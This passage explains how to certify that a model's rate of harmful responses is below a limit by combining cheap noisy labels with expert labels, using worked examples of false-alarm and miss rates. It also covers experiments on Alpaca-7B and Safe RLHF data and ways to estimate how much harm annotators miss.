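Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 10,000 cheap labels and 1,000 expert labels, 50 of which are harmful. If the cheap labels flag 5% of harmless responses (a) and miss 20% of harmful ones (m), they would flag 8.75% of responses from a policy exactly at the limit (q). To pass, a policy has to stay below 7.5% flagged, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 3.3%. The expert labels alone would be less strict, passing a policy with 3.8% harmful responses. The cheap labels help only if they contain fewer false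 alarms. If a were 0.5%, a policy could pass with a true harm rate of 4.1%.

Stricter limits require even better judges. With a limit of 1%, *a* at 5% and ten harmful responses in the expert set, the flagged rate would have to be below 4.5%, so even a policy that never did harm would usually fail.

In experiments that included Alpaca-7B and Safe RLHF's data, Feng and colleagues' test kept the rate of wrong certifications at the intended level. When the judge was reliable, the test recognised acceptable models much better than human labels alone did. The formula uses a normal approximation that becomes less accurate when failures are rare, so the researchers recommend exact bounds in those cases.

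Developers can also measure m by mixing known harmful responses into the annotators' work. If annotators flag 80 of 100 such responses, they miss about 20% of that kind of harm, but this is little evidence about kinds that nobody planted. An AI assistant that points out possible problems can lower m, but it helps less if it learned what counts as harmful from the same annotators. Experts overlook harm too. If they miss a fifth of it, the 1.4% in the audit example becomes 1.75%, and comparing annotators with those experts would not reveal the difference.
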